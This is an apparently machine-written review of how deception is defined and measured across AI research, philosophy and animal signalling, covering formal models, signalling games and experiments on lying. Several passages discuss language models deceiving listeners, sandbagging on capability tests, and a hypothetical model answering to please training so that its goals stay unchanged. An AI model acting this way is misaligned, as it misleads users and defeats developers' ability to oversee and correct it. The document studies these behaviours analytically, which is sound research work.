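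In 2022, Ward and colleagues expected that a definition based on honesty would exclude the unread report. The 2023 conditions do not obviously exclude it. Suppose an attack is coming and the human, without the report, acts as though none is. The AI would have withheld the report whatever it contained, so by the behavioural test the AI does not believe that no attack is coming. The remaining condition is intention. If the human was never going to launch, the AI would have no reason to prefer either action, so the test for intention is inconclusive.

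The umpire avoids being classed as a deceiver only because his calls depend on what he sees. Suppose a weak defender mistakenly thinks it is strong but would have defended anyway. Its behaviour does not depend on its strength either, so by this test it does not believe it is strong, and the definition seems to class it as a deceiver. This is a weakness in the definition, since the third condition was meant to protect agents who are mistaken.

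### Where the nested beliefs went

Nothing in these conditions requires the deceiver to have a belief about the target's belief. Even the intention concerns only what the target does.

Dennett's dog scratched at the door to get her master out of his chair. If he had already been standing, she would not have needed to scratch, so she intended him to get up. He acted as though she wanted to go out, and he would have stayed seated if he had known that she didn't. She would have scratched whether or not she wanted to go out. The dog therefore deceived him under the 2023 definition, whether she predicted his belief or had merely learned that scratching makes him walk to the door.

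The person applying the definition, not the deceiver, has to reason about the target's mind and work out what the target would have done with better information. This suits researchers who can run a program in altered situations but cannot tell what it represents. However, the definition does not distinguish a hustler who thinks about what the stranger will conclude from one who has only picked up a profitable habit.

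### Donald's model of Ivan

Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, take the opposite approach and write the deceiver's model of the target into the program. Their deceiver, Donald, intends to make Ivan believe something that Donald thinks is false, to achieve some further goal. Donald must have a theory of Ivan's mind. They say that without one, any false belief Ivan ends up with could have come from some random action, so it does not count as deception.

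Suppose Donald sells cars, like the agent in an earlier program that the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020) describes. Ivan thinks that a car with new brakes is safe, and asks whether this one has new brakes. It doesn't, and it isn't safe, but Donald wants Ivan to think it is. The program gives Donald the belief

B_Donald( B_Ivan( new brakes → safe ) )

which is a second-order belief written out in symbols. Donald tries each possible answer on his copy of Ivan's beliefs. Adding "it has no new brakes" does not lead to "safe", but adding "it has new brakes" does, so Donald considers lying.

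Donald then estimates his chance of success by multiplying Ivan's trust in him, his own communicative skill and his confidence in his model of Ivan. With values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, the result is about 0.26. A "reckless" Donald lies if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a "cautious" one only if it is at least 0.75.

If Ivan is sceptical, he assumes the opposite of whatever he hears unless his trust is at least 0.75. The reckless Donald lies, Ivan reverses the lie, and the deception fails. The cautious Donald decides that lying is too risky and admits that the brakes are old. Ivan reverses this too and concludes that the car is safe, which is what Donald wanted him to believe.

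Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception". Cao Cao made a similar mistake on Huarong Road, but Kongming lit the fires there to cause it. They think that Donald would need a higher-order theory of mind to exploit a sceptic deliberately. But he may not need one. If he knew that Ivan reverses every answer, he could run the same simulation with that rule in place of the assumption that Ivan believes him. He would need a second-order belief about what Ivan will conclude, but no belief about why Ivan is suspicious.

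The handbook adds that lying and bullshitting, unlike deception, can cause a false belief without a theory of mind. Sobel separates lying from deception for a similar reason. But Sarkadi and colleagues' contrast between planned and random actions leaves out trained programs. The red soldier's walk to the trees is hardly random, even if the soldier never predicts how blue will interpret it. Their approach is clearest when a designer has written down the beliefs and rules of inference, as in Donald's case, and much harder to apply to a trained neural network.

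### Measuring what happens to the listener

Both approaches give a yes-or-no answer. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) measures degrees of deception by how much worse off the listener is. In its example, Sam is selling a house and tells Luca about some of its features, and Luca decides whether to visit. What Sam knows about the house is part of his type in Harsanyi's sense.

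The measure is the listener's *regret*:

regret = expected reward from acting on the original beliefs − expected reward after the conversation

Sam is deceptive if this is positive and altruistic if it is negative. The reward can be what Luca gains in practice, or the accuracy of his beliefs.

Suppose Luca gains 1 by visiting a suitable house and loses 1 by visiting an unsuitable one. He thinks there is a 40% chance that this house is suitable, so he would stay at home. In fact it is unsuitable. Sam praises the garden and doesn't mention the damp. Luca's estimate rises to 70%, so he visits and loses 1. His regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. If his reward is instead the probability he gives to the truth, the regret is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Sam has deceived him by either measure without saying anything false.

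Complete silence about the house would have caused no regret, so this measure, unlike Sobel's, would not count it as deceptive.

Nested beliefs reappear in Abdulhai and colleagues' model of the speaker. When Sam plans what to say, he has to consider the house, Luca's beliefs about it, and Luca's beliefs about how Sam chooses what to say. Sam may be unsure of Luca's beliefs and may have to rely on a simple model of a trusting listener. But an observer who knows Luca's beliefs and rewards can calculate the regret without knowing what Sam thought about them.

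To test the measure, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate conversations about a house, conversations between a nutritionist and a patient, and small talk between colleagues. These are the correlations between the scores and the people's ratings:

| Score | House | Nutrition | Small talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical regret | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Belief regret | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
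| Both combined | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Rating by GPT-4 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

In all three situations, damage to beliefs correlated more strongly with people's judgements than practical losses did. The combined score had the strongest correlation, but its weights came from a regression, which gives it an advantage over either part alone. Most of the correlations are modest, so people evidently consider other factors too.

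### Language models as speakers

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) later applied the idea to conversations between language models. Its measure, *belief misalignment*, is the average increase, per statement by the speaker, in the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth. If a house has no garage and two statements raise the buyer's belief in one from 50% to 90%, the score is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. A separate language model estimated the listener's beliefs from the conversation.

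Twenty people rated 60 conversations, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment. The correlation was 0.74 for a modified version of regret, which counts the size of every change in belief whether it helps or harms the listener, and 0.61 for the proportion of false statements. With so few conversations, the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 could be due to chance.

The speakers were models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama 3.1, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models deceived in about 26% of turns without being asked to. Training to follow instructions had mixed effects. The larger Llama model's misalignment score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rose from 0.20 to 0.67 when selling a house but fell from 0.52 to 0.33 when giving nutrition advice. Both tasks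 involve persuasion, but a nutritionist has less to gain than a seller from misleading people.

They also trained a smaller Llama model with a penalty for belief misalignment, roughly the reverse of the reward that Sarkar and colleagues gave their imposters. In the house task, its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Its average task reward was also lower (0.40 versus 0.53), although the results varied widely. A seller who avoids every awkward subject would escape the penalty, because the buyer's beliefs would not change.

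These listeners were not told to suspect anything, and in the formal model they take almost every stated fact as true. The scores therefore measure how far a speaker would mislead a trusting listener. A buyer who is skeptical of sales talk might end up with accurate beliefs after the same conversation.

### Applying the definitions to current models

The survey *AI Deception* returns to the kind of functional definition that biologists use for animal signals. Under this definition, a system's output is deceptive if the target's response benefits or could benefit the system, the response is reasonable given what the target believes, and that belief conflicts with what the system believes. The weak defender meets this definition, but the AI with the unreadable coordinates doesn't because it gains nothing from the human's guess.

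The survey's definition is meant to avoid assumptions about the system's mind, but its last condition refers to the system's belief. Applying the definition therefore still requires a way to find out what the system believes, such as Ward and colleagues' behavioural test.

In practice, much of the difficulty is telling deception from error. A language model that invents a reference because it lacks the real one has made a mistake, even if the user is impressed. The survey treats such errors as deception if they become more likely when they benefit the model, recur in similar situations, and demonstrably change what people believe and do. It also counts *sandbagging* as deception, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, much as the hustler misses easy shots.

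Models that reason about their own training are a harder case. According to the forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, there is evidence that models sometimes consider how their behaviour will affect later checkpoints (saved stages of training), which they sometimes describe as future versions of themselves. Suppose a model in training gives the answer it expects to be rewarded instead of the one it believes is right, and writes in its reasoning that this will keep the training from changing its goals.

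If this is deception about the model's type, the target is the training process or the people running it. Under Ward and colleagues' 2023 definition, we would need to know whether the model would have answered differently if training could no longer change it, and whether the target acted as though the answer was sincere. Sarkadi and colleagues' definition would require evidence that the model had worked out what the target would conclude. Abdulhai and colleagues' measures don't depend on the model's reasoning. They compare the developers' beliefs or results with what they would have been without the answer. Under the survey's definition, we would have to show that the model stood to benefit and that the answer gave the target a belief the model did not share. One episode could not show that the behaviour recurs when it benefits the model.

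The model's written reasoning helps with some of this, but according to the survey, it may not reveal a genuine intention. OpenAI found that some of its models reasoned so elaborately about tests and rewards that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training.

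## The packed suitcase and the firefly: definitions in philosophy

Ward and colleagues started from a philosopher's definition of deception, while *AI Deception* borrowed from biologists who study animal signals, and the two kinds of definition apply to very different deceivers.

In his lectures on ethics, Kant describes a man who tries to catch a thief by packing a bag as though he were going on holiday. The man says nothing. His plan works if the thief sees the bag, concludes that the house will be empty and breaks in.

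Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* hunt with a similar trick. When a male of another genus, *Photinus*, flashes for a mate, a *Photuris* female may answer with the flash of a *Photinus* female and eat him when he flies down to her. Both the thief and the male firefly are mistaken about a type, since the thief is wrong about the man's plans and the male is wrong about the female's species. But the man has thought about what the thief will believe, while the female firefly presumably has no idea that males have beliefs.

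### Intending to cause a false belief

One dictionary defines "deceive" as causing someone to believe what is false. By that definition, a red lamp shining on a white wall deceives anyone who thinks the wall is red. James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore starts from a narrower, traditional definition, in which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or thinks is false.

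Deceiving in this sense, unlike lying, requires success. If the thief sees through the plan, the man has only tried to deceive him.

It is less clear whether the deceiver must think the belief is false. Suppose Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is in fact dangerous. Carson, whose definition Ward and colleagues adopted, counts this as deception because Michael didn't believe what he got her to believe.

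The traditional definition also seems to require a new belief. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, in a 1977 article called *The Intent to Deceive*, distinguish four effects on the target, each of which the deceiver can either cause or merely allow. Applied to the man and the thief, their eight kinds of deception might look like this:

| Effect on the thief | The man causes it | The man allows it |
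|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | Packs a bag in view of the thief | Sees the thief mistake old clothes for luggage and says nothing |
| Keeps a false belief | Leaves the lights off so that the thief goes on thinking he is away | Doesn't tell the thief that he is back |
| Loses a true belief | Distracts the thief so that he forgets about the alarm | Lets someone else distract him |
| Fails to gain a true belief | Hides the alarm | Doesn't mention the alarm |

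Few would object to the second row, at least when the thief would otherwise have found out the truth. The bottom two rows are more controversial. Mahon objects that not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga, and that a person who hides the truth may only be keeping others ignorant of it. Chisholm and Feehan admit that Augustine and Aquinas did not call this deception.

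Aitchison and colleagues' bonus and Sobel's definition also differ here, because hiding the alarm earns no bonus but can be deceptive under Sobel's definition.

Some philosophers add that the false belief must rest on evidence. If Andrew deliberately makes Ben believe that there are vampires in England by operating on Ben's brain, that does not seem to be deception. Andrew does deceive Ben if he writes a book that purports to prove that vampires exist and the book convinces Ben. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the deceiver must also have produced the evidence, so Andrew would not deceive Ben by getting him to read somebody else's book. That seems too strict if Andrew chose the book because he knew it was wrong and persuasive.

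### Less than a belief

The thief may never become sure that the house is empty. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that the owner is away on any given night, and will break in if the chance reaches 30%. Suppose also that he would see a packed bag 60% of the time if the owner was leaving and 10% of the time if he wasn't. After seeing the bag, he puts the chance at

0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.4

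He still thinks the owner is probably at home, but he breaks in anyway. The trick worked as planned, but the traditional definition does not apply because he has no outright false belief.

In *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation* (2019), Krstić and Saville argue that a person can deceive someone who is uncertain without adding a false premise to the target's reasoning. The thief's premises could all be true, since people who are leaving pack more often and this man has packed. For deception, they require covert manipulation of the target's response.

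Cohen notes in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (2023) that some philosophers hold the opposite view, that all manipulation is deception. The bargaining game gives a reason to doubt this, because a receiver in that game could manipulate a simple sender without giving it any false belief.

### Where the second-order belief comes in

The traditional definition does not mention beliefs about beliefs, but it is hard to satisfy without them. If the man intends the thief to believe that he is leaving, he must be able to represent the thief as having that belief.

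The evidence condition also requires the deceiver to predict how the target will interpret the evidence. The man with the bag has to predict how the thief will interpret it, just as the pool hustler had to predict how the stranger would interpret a miss. A surgeon who could implant beliefs would need to know about Ben's brain, but not how Ben interprets what he sees.

Only the deceiver needs the second-order belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows infants, dogs and possibly chimpanzees as targets, because a target needs only beliefs of its own. If deception can be unintentional, as Chisholm and Feehan thought, the deceiver doesn't need the second-order belief either. Someone who announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, may lead a listener to expect a talk on C. S. Lewis without having thought about the listener's beliefs.

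Deception about what one knows can require another order of belief. In one of Mahon's examples, a crime boss, Maximilian, secretly thinks that his henchman Alessandro is a police informant. He tells Alessandro that there are no informants in the organisation. If Alessandro is an informant, he knows that this is false, and Maximilian does not expect him to believe it. Maximilian wants Alessandro to believe that Maximilian believes it. The false belief he hopes to cause is second-order, so his belief about it is third-order.

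### Benefit in place of intention

The traditional definition requires an intention, so it excludes the firefly, along with insects that merely look like something else. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (2019), Fallis and Lewis explain what could replace this requirement. A definition of deception has to exclude accidents, such as when a man packs for a real holiday, cancels it and surprises a burglar. Requiring an intention excludes them, but so does requiring a benefit that makes the behaviour recur. If a predatory firefly gets more food by flashing like a *Photinus* female, she will have more offspring that do the same.

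Brian Skyrms developed this idea in his book *Signals* (2010), using a kind of game that David Lewis introduced in 1969. As in Sobel's model, a sender who knows the state of the world signals to a receiver, who then chooses an act. The signals have no meaning at first, but acquire it as a pattern of use forms through the players' choices or through evolution.

Skyrms calls a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically and gains by it while the receiver loses. He measures the gain and the loss against what each would have got if the receiver had known the true state. The probabilities depend only on how often each state occurs with each signal. They need not be anyone's beliefs, because Skyrms wanted the theory to cover bacteria.

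### A half-truth about three states

Fallis and Lewis illustrate one of Skyrms's games with an imaginary species. A female is terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, with equal probability, and a male has to choose where to mate. In each cell, her payoff comes first and his second:

| Female | On land | In the water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
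| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females send one signal and aquatic females send another. A male who receives the shared signal gives "terrestrial" and "amphibious" a probability of ½ each. He takes the female to the beach because it guarantees him a payoff of 8, while land or water would give him only 5 on average.

If the female is amphibious, the signal has raised the probability of the truth from ⅓ to ½. But it has raised the probability of "terrestrial" by the same amount, so it is misleading by Skyrms's definition. She earns 10 instead of the 2 she would have earned if he had known her type, and he earns 8 instead of 10, so the signal is also deceptive. Aitchison and colleagues' bonus would penalise it by 0.41, because the male has become more confident of the truth. It would not be deceptive by Sobel's definition either, since the only other signal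 in use would have convinced him that she was aquatic.

Fallis and Lewis reply with a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so your probabilities move from ⅓ for each cup to ½, ½ and 0, exactly as the male's did. Nobody has misled you, even though your probability that the ball is under the other empty cup has gone up.

Under Skyrms's definition, two misleading steps can also add up to a clear improvement. Suppose state 1 is true, and the probabilities of the three states go from (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and then to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Both steps are misleading, because state 2 becomes more probable in the first and state 3 in the second. Yet after both steps, state 1 is more probable than it was at the start, and both false states are less probable.

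Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate. By this standard, the half-truth is not misleading, and Skyrms's argument against Kant, who held that universal deception is impossible, no longer works. Skyrms had described a similar game in which every signal was deceptive by his definition, but each one only ruled out a false state.

They also object to the way Skyrms measures benefit. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4. She would earn 0 if the receiver knew the truth, so by Skyrms's standard she benefits. But a different signal, which reveals nothing, would earn her 12. Natural selection would make the misleading signal rarer, so it looks more like a mistake than a deception.

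In another game, Skyrms's definition excludes a case that seems deceptive. The females have only two signals, so amphibious and aquatic females share one. Males who receive the shared signal do what suits aquatic females, and an amphibious female earns 2. She can earn 5 by sending the terrestrial signal instead, so this habit spreads. When two in seven amphibious females have adopted it, a male who receives the terrestrial signal assigns a probability of only 2/9 to the sender being amphibious, down from ⅓. The signal misleads him, and selection favours it because of how he responds. But she would have earned 10 if he had known the truth, so under Skyrms's definition she does not benefit and the signal is not deceptive.

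Once more than half of the amphibious females send the terrestrial signal, the signal raises the male's probability that the sender is amphibious above ⅓. The deception is then so common that the signal no longer lowers his confidence in the truth.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests that a use of a signal is deceptive if making it more common would undermine the signalling. Fallis and Lewis answer with a variant of the beach game. Terrestrial females send signal 1 seven times in nine and signal 2 otherwise, and amphibious females do the reverse. An amphibious female who sends signal 1 misleads the male, but he would still go to the beach on receiving it even if all amphibious females always sent it. If they sent signal 2 more than eight times in nine, however, he would respond to it by going to the water instead. Godfrey-Smith's test therefore classifies their use of signal 2 as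 deceptive, although it does not mislead the male, and fails to classify their use of signal 1 as deceptive.

### The firefly after its prey has adapted

In the forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* (2020), Zack Davis puts numbers on the firefly. A male exploring a patch of forest may find a mate, a predator or nothing. Suppose that mates always flash, and that predators have recently begun to do so too:

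| | Mate | Predator | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any flash | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| After a flash, if males have not adapted | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| After a flash, if males have adapted | 67% | 33% | 0% |

At first, a predator's flash makes a male firefly certain of something false. After males have adapted, the same flash doubles the probability he assigns to the flash coming from a predator. He still flies down if a two-thirds chance of mating is worth the risk.

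Fallis and Lewis accept the awkward consequence that the firefly is sneaky but no longer deceptive. Its flash now only rules out "nothing", as the shell game rules out a cup. This resembles the dispute about bluffing in equilibrium, except that here the flash isn't deceptive even by Sobel's definition, because if every predator flashes, a predator that stayed dark would have led the male to rule out predators altogether.

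A reader of Davis's post objected that becoming more confident of the truth does not always help. Suppose you are looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two witnesses in three are helpful and tell the truth, and the rest point in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and an unhelpful witness says "south". Your probability that it is in the north rises from 25% to 33%, but your probability that it is in the south rises to 67%, so you walk directly away from the object.

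Fallis and Lewis leave open how to measure accuracy and say that their argument doesn't depend on it. But the choice matters in this case. If only the probability of the truth counts, the witness has helped you. The *Brier score* adds up the squared errors in all the probabilities, so a lower score is better. It rises from 0.75 to 0.89, so by this measure the witness has misled you.

The measures can also give conflicting results for the firefly. With Davis's numbers, the flash improves the adapted male's Brier score from 1.06 to 0.89. But if predators were ten times rarer, and "nothing" correspondingly more common, a flash would raise the probability of a mate from 33% to 95% and of a predator from under 2% to about 5%. If the flash came from a predator, the male's Brier score would worsen from 1.50 to 1.81. Fallis and Lewis have argued elsewhere that the Brier score is a poor measure, and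 they hold that eliminating a false possibility is always progress, but the male flew down because he was almost certain of finding a mate.

### A fair code with misleading signals

Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation* (2019), objects to judging signals one at a time. He treats the sender and the receiver as two engineers who together build a channel that turns states into acts. Each has a measure of how badly the channel performs, called *distortion*, which is 0 for the best payoff in the table and 1 for the worst.

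In the beach game, the half-truth gives the female an average of 10 and the male 8.67. If she always revealed her type, she would average 4.67 and he would average 10. Martínez considers several compromises, including one exactly halfway between these two outcomes, where she averages 7.33 and he averages 9.33. To reach it, they can use a code in which each signal tells the male where to go:

| Female | "Land" | "Water" | "Beach" |
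|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Amphibious | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Aquatic | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When an amphibious female signals "beach", the male's probability for "amphibious" falls from 33% to 30%, and his probability for "terrestrial" rises to 70%. The signal is misleading by Skyrms's definition and by every measure of accuracy that Martínez tries, and it earns her 10 instead of 2. A code designed to be fair to both sides therefore contains deceptive signals.

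The result is stranger under Fallis and Lewis's corrected standard, by which the half-truth that is best for the female never misleads anyone, while the compromise that is better for the male sometimes does. How often a code misleads the receiver is evidently a poor measure of how well it serves him.

Martínez accepts that misleadingness plus benefit captures an important part of deception, but he rejects describing such signals as manipulation. He thinks the receiver has as much power as the sender, because the receiver can refuse to go to the beach. If the female manipulates the receiver when they settle on her favourite code, then he also manipulates her when they settle on his.

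One answer is that a signal can be deceptive without being exploitative. Fallis and Lewis drop Skyrms's condition that the receiver must lose, partly because people can deceive each other out of kindness. The amphibious female's signal can then be deceptive even if the male is glad to have the code. Martínez's compromise is also not an equilibrium. A cooperative pair could design it, but selfish players would not keep to it, because a terrestrial or amphibious female would earn more by always signalling "beach".

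Davis's *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* (2021) gives a human example. During a shortage, a health agency advises the public against buying face masks so that doctors can have them. Judged only as a link between the state of the world and what people do, the advice may be good. Davis still wants to distinguish signals meant to show people what the world is like from signals meant to control their decisions. A reader added that the agency would have less credibility the next time it gave advice, an effect that a single-round game leaves out.

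### How a signal can be false

These games raise a puzzle about meaning. If a signal means whatever its use makes probable, the flash means "*Photinus* mate or hungry *Photuris*". That is true whichever female sends it, so no flash could be false.

Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, argue that a signal gets its meaning only from the uses in which sender and receiver want the same thing. *Photinus* males and females both gain by finding each other, so the female's flash means "I am a *Photinus* female, ready to mate". The signal is false when a *Photuris* female sends it. Similarly, "wolf" means wolf even if most cries of "wolf" come from a boy who is lying.

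They also simulate how an agent could learn to exploit such a meaning. Some capuchin monkeys give false alarm calls and take the food that others abandon. In the model, a sender and a receiver start with urns containing one ball for each option. Each draws a ball to decide what to do, and adds another of the same kind if the choice works. After a million rounds, they nearly always have a reliable alarm call. The sender then gets two more urns, one for ordinary situations and one for safe chances to steal, each with a "lie" ball and a "no lie" ball. If a lie makes the receiver flee, the sender adds two more "lie" balls to the urn it drew from.

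The sender usually learns to lie when it is safe and to be honest otherwise. Lying is safe in a quarter of rounds. If it were safe much more often, the lies would eventually make the alarm meaningless. Skyrms and Barrett say that the senders "knew they were lying", but the model consists only of urns and balls. These represent when lying is safe and how often it has been rewarded, not what the receiver believes.

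Skyrms and Barrett's theory does not cover signals that lack a setting of common interest, such as a bet in poker. A false signal also does not necessarily mislead. The adapted male has allowed for predators, but a predator's flash is still false. In Sobel's terms, they have explained how a firefly can lie, but showing that she deceives takes a further step.

Fallis and Lewis take that step in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021). They reverse their earlier verdict on the firefly, now counting mimicry as deception, and offer a new account of content to explain how the receiver is misled. On this account, deception depends on what a signal means as well as on how it shifts the probabilities.

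### One concept or two?

Sobel and Sarkadi et al. say that deception requires a theory of mind, and the traditional definition implies much the same. Someone who agrees can say that biologists use the word loosely, and that the firefly only does something similar to what the man does. This position sharply distinguishes deceiving someone from merely misleading them.

But the intention requirement was largely meant to exclude accidents, and the firefly's flash is not accidental, since predators keep flashing because males mistake them for mates. Requiring an intention also makes self-deception hard to explain. As Krstić points out in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), which proposes a unified account of the two, you cannot intentionally deceive yourself if you know your own plans.

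*Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte 2023) proposes a single definition for people and animals. On this definition, a deceptive trait partly copies something else, and its function is to cause the same representation in the target that the original would cause, but with false content. A stick insect copies a branch, and the predatory firefly copies a mate. Monarch and viceroy butterflies also resemble each other, but this is not deception, because both taste bad and a bird that avoids either one has not made a mistake. The man with the suitcase fits the definition because he copies what travellers do to produce the belief that a real traveller would produce. He used his second-order belief to find a suitable copy, whereas the firefly got hers from natural selection.

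The definition is less convincing for a man who says nothing about his alarm, since silence does not obviously copy anything. The definition also depends on solving the puzzle about false content. And if a trait gets its function from past selection, the first predator that happened to flash like a mate was not deceiving males, even though her flash misled them more than any later one did.

There may be two concepts of deception. Davis quotes the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, who suspects that "no neat, unitary concept" underlies our judgements about deception, because we base them on human behaviour. The two cases support different predictions. If the man learns that the thief has heard about the trick with the bag, he can cancel the milk instead, even if he has never tried that. In the evolutionary models, a predator whose flash stops working can't change its tactic this way, and a better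 signal has to spread over generations.

A functional definition with planned deception as a special case seems the best of the three positions. It explains why both the bag and the flash count as deception, since each is there because it misleads. Planned deception still needs its own definition, because a deceiver that predicts how others will interpret its actions can deceive in situations new to it and its ancestors.

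## Experiments on whether deceiving takes beliefs about beliefs

Experiments can test whether people who deceive well succeed by working out what the target will believe, and whether people could deceive at all without beliefs about beliefs. Whether the firefly counts as a deceiver depends on how deception is defined, and no experiment can settle whether that definition should include nested beliefs.

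The rival explanation is that people learn rules about what works. A child who has won sweets by pointing to the wrong cup may just keep pointing to it, much as Dennett's dog may have learned that scratching at the door gets someone out of the chair. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary what the target knows and prevent the deceiver from learning what works by trial and error.

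### Crumbs on the kitchen floor

Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Leave a trace*, asked people to plan a theft in which one of two housemates takes a snack from the fridge and drops crumbs somewhere on the way back to their room. A detective sees where the crumbs are and where each housemate started, and judges who did it.

The model starts with a naive suspect, who takes a short path. A naive detective assumes the suspect does this and applies Bayes' rule. Suppose Ann's way home is 10 tiles long and always crosses the tile with the crumbs, while Bob's is 20 tiles long and crosses it half the time. The chance of crumbs on that tile is 1/10 if Ann is the thief and 1/40 if Bob is, so the detective is 80% sure Ann is the thief.

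A sophisticated suspect predicts this verdict and chooses a path with a low cost:

cost = *w* × path length + (1 − *w*) × chance of being accused

Suppose that, on the model's scale from 0 to 1, Ann's direct path has length 0.2 and an 80% chance of accusation, while a detour past Bob's door has length 0.3 and a 30% chance. With *w* at 0.7, the value that best fitted the participants, the direct path scores 0.38 and the detour 0.30, so she takes the detour because its score is lower. With *w* at 0.9, she would take the direct path. A sophisticated detective assumes that suspects plan like this, which requires a third-order belief.

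In the first experiment, 100 people drew paths through nine flats. Half were fetching a snack, while the other half were stealing one and wanted to avoid leaving obvious evidence. Both groups took similar paths to the fridge, but the thieves' return paths were about two tiles longer, and the thieves often wandered around the kitchen. The model predicted a difference of 4.5 tiles.

No detective judged these paths, so the thieves could not have learned to take detours by seeing whether they worked during the experiment. But a thief who followed a simple rule, such as "don't walk straight home", would also take longer to get back. Teo and colleagues compared their model with random paths and with the answers of GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, but not with a rule of this kind.

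The researchers did test a simple rule for detectives. Another 100 people saw crumbs and moved a slider between the two suspects. Those who knew that the thief was trying not to leave incriminating evidence placed it about 10 points closer to "uncertain", on a scale that ran 50 points in each direction. The table compares three explanations of their answers using a standard measure of fit that penalises extra adjustable numbers, with lower scores being better.

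| Explanation | Ordinary snack | Deceptive thief |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive model | 206 | 203 |
| Suspects take random paths | 201 | 203 |
| Distances from each suspect to the fridge and to the crumbs | 207 | 185 |

The distances, which involve no reasoning about anybody's plans, best explained judgements about deceptive thieves. The predictions got worse when Teo and colleagues replaced the model's simulated thieves with the paths people drew in the first experiment, perhaps because people avoided zigzags and so left many tiles unused.

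Teo and colleagues conclude that people are good at planning deceptive actions but struggle to reason about other people's deceptive actions. The second conclusion is uncertain. A thief who takes a roundabout path leaves less informative crumbs, so a detective should be less sure, and the recursive model also predicts this lower confidence. The detectives may have used a shortcut to make the right adjustment.

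### Lies that fit the listener's view

Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, tested whether liars adjust to what a particular listener believes, an adjustment that a simple rule about lying would not account for.

In their game, a sender draws ten marbles from a box and reports how many are red. If the receiver accepts the report, the sender scores a point for each red marble reported and the receiver a point for each blue one. If the receiver rejects a lie, the sender loses 5 points and the receiver gains 5. If the receiver rejects a true report, the receiver loses 5 points and the sender loses none.

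The players aimed to finish as far ahead as possible. Given these payoffs, a receiver should reject a report of *k* red marbles if the probability of a lie is above 5/(5 + 2*k*). This threshold is 45% for a report of 3 but only 26% for a report of 7, so a receiver should reject a higher report on weaker suspicion.

In the first experiment, 212 students played 100 rounds, alternating between the two roles, against a computer that they took for a person. These are the results when senders gained from red marbles:

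| Red marbles in the box | Average false report after drawing 5 red | Report that receivers were most likely to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.80 | 2.52 |
| 50% | 5.48 | 3.61 |
| 80% | 6.33 | 4.59 |

Senders told bigger lies when the box made them more plausible. With a box that was 20% red, the average false report was slightly below the truth. Some senders may have expected the receiver to disbelieve a true 5, though Oey and colleagues also counted accidental errors as lies.

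These results count against three simpler explanations. If people just dislike telling big lies, or exaggerate by a fixed amount, the contents of the box should not matter. The contents also should not matter to a sender who thinks receivers reject reports at random, because such a sender would always tell the biggest lie. But a sender who chose numbers that seemed plausible to himself would produce the same pattern, since both players saw the same box.

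In the second experiment, with 258 students, the receiver could see only part of the box through a window. The sender saw the whole box and knew which part the receiver could see. For example, 20% of all the marbles might be red, but 80% of the visible ones. Senders lied more often when the receiver saw mostly red marbles. The receiver's view accounted for about 12% of the variation in the size of their lies, compared with 0.3% for the true contents of the box.

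This is good evidence for second-order beliefs, because the sender's belief about the box and his belief about the receiver's belief would have led to different lies. Even a sender who followed a rule such as "stay near the proportion of red that the other player can see" would have to keep track of how the receiver's view differed from his own. Senders' estimates of what receivers believed were imperfect and were influenced by what the senders themselves knew about the box.

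The players had little chance to learn from results because, after the practice rounds, they never found out whether a particular lie had worked and saw only running totals every fifth round. Over 100 rounds, senders improved by just 0.7 points. Alternating roles may have helped senders by making them think about the receiver more than they otherwise would. The results are averages over many people, and Oey and colleagues caution that individuals may reason differently.

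### Bargainers who look honest

In the marble game, the sender lies about a single draw. A deceiver can also hide the rule that connects what he says to what he knows.

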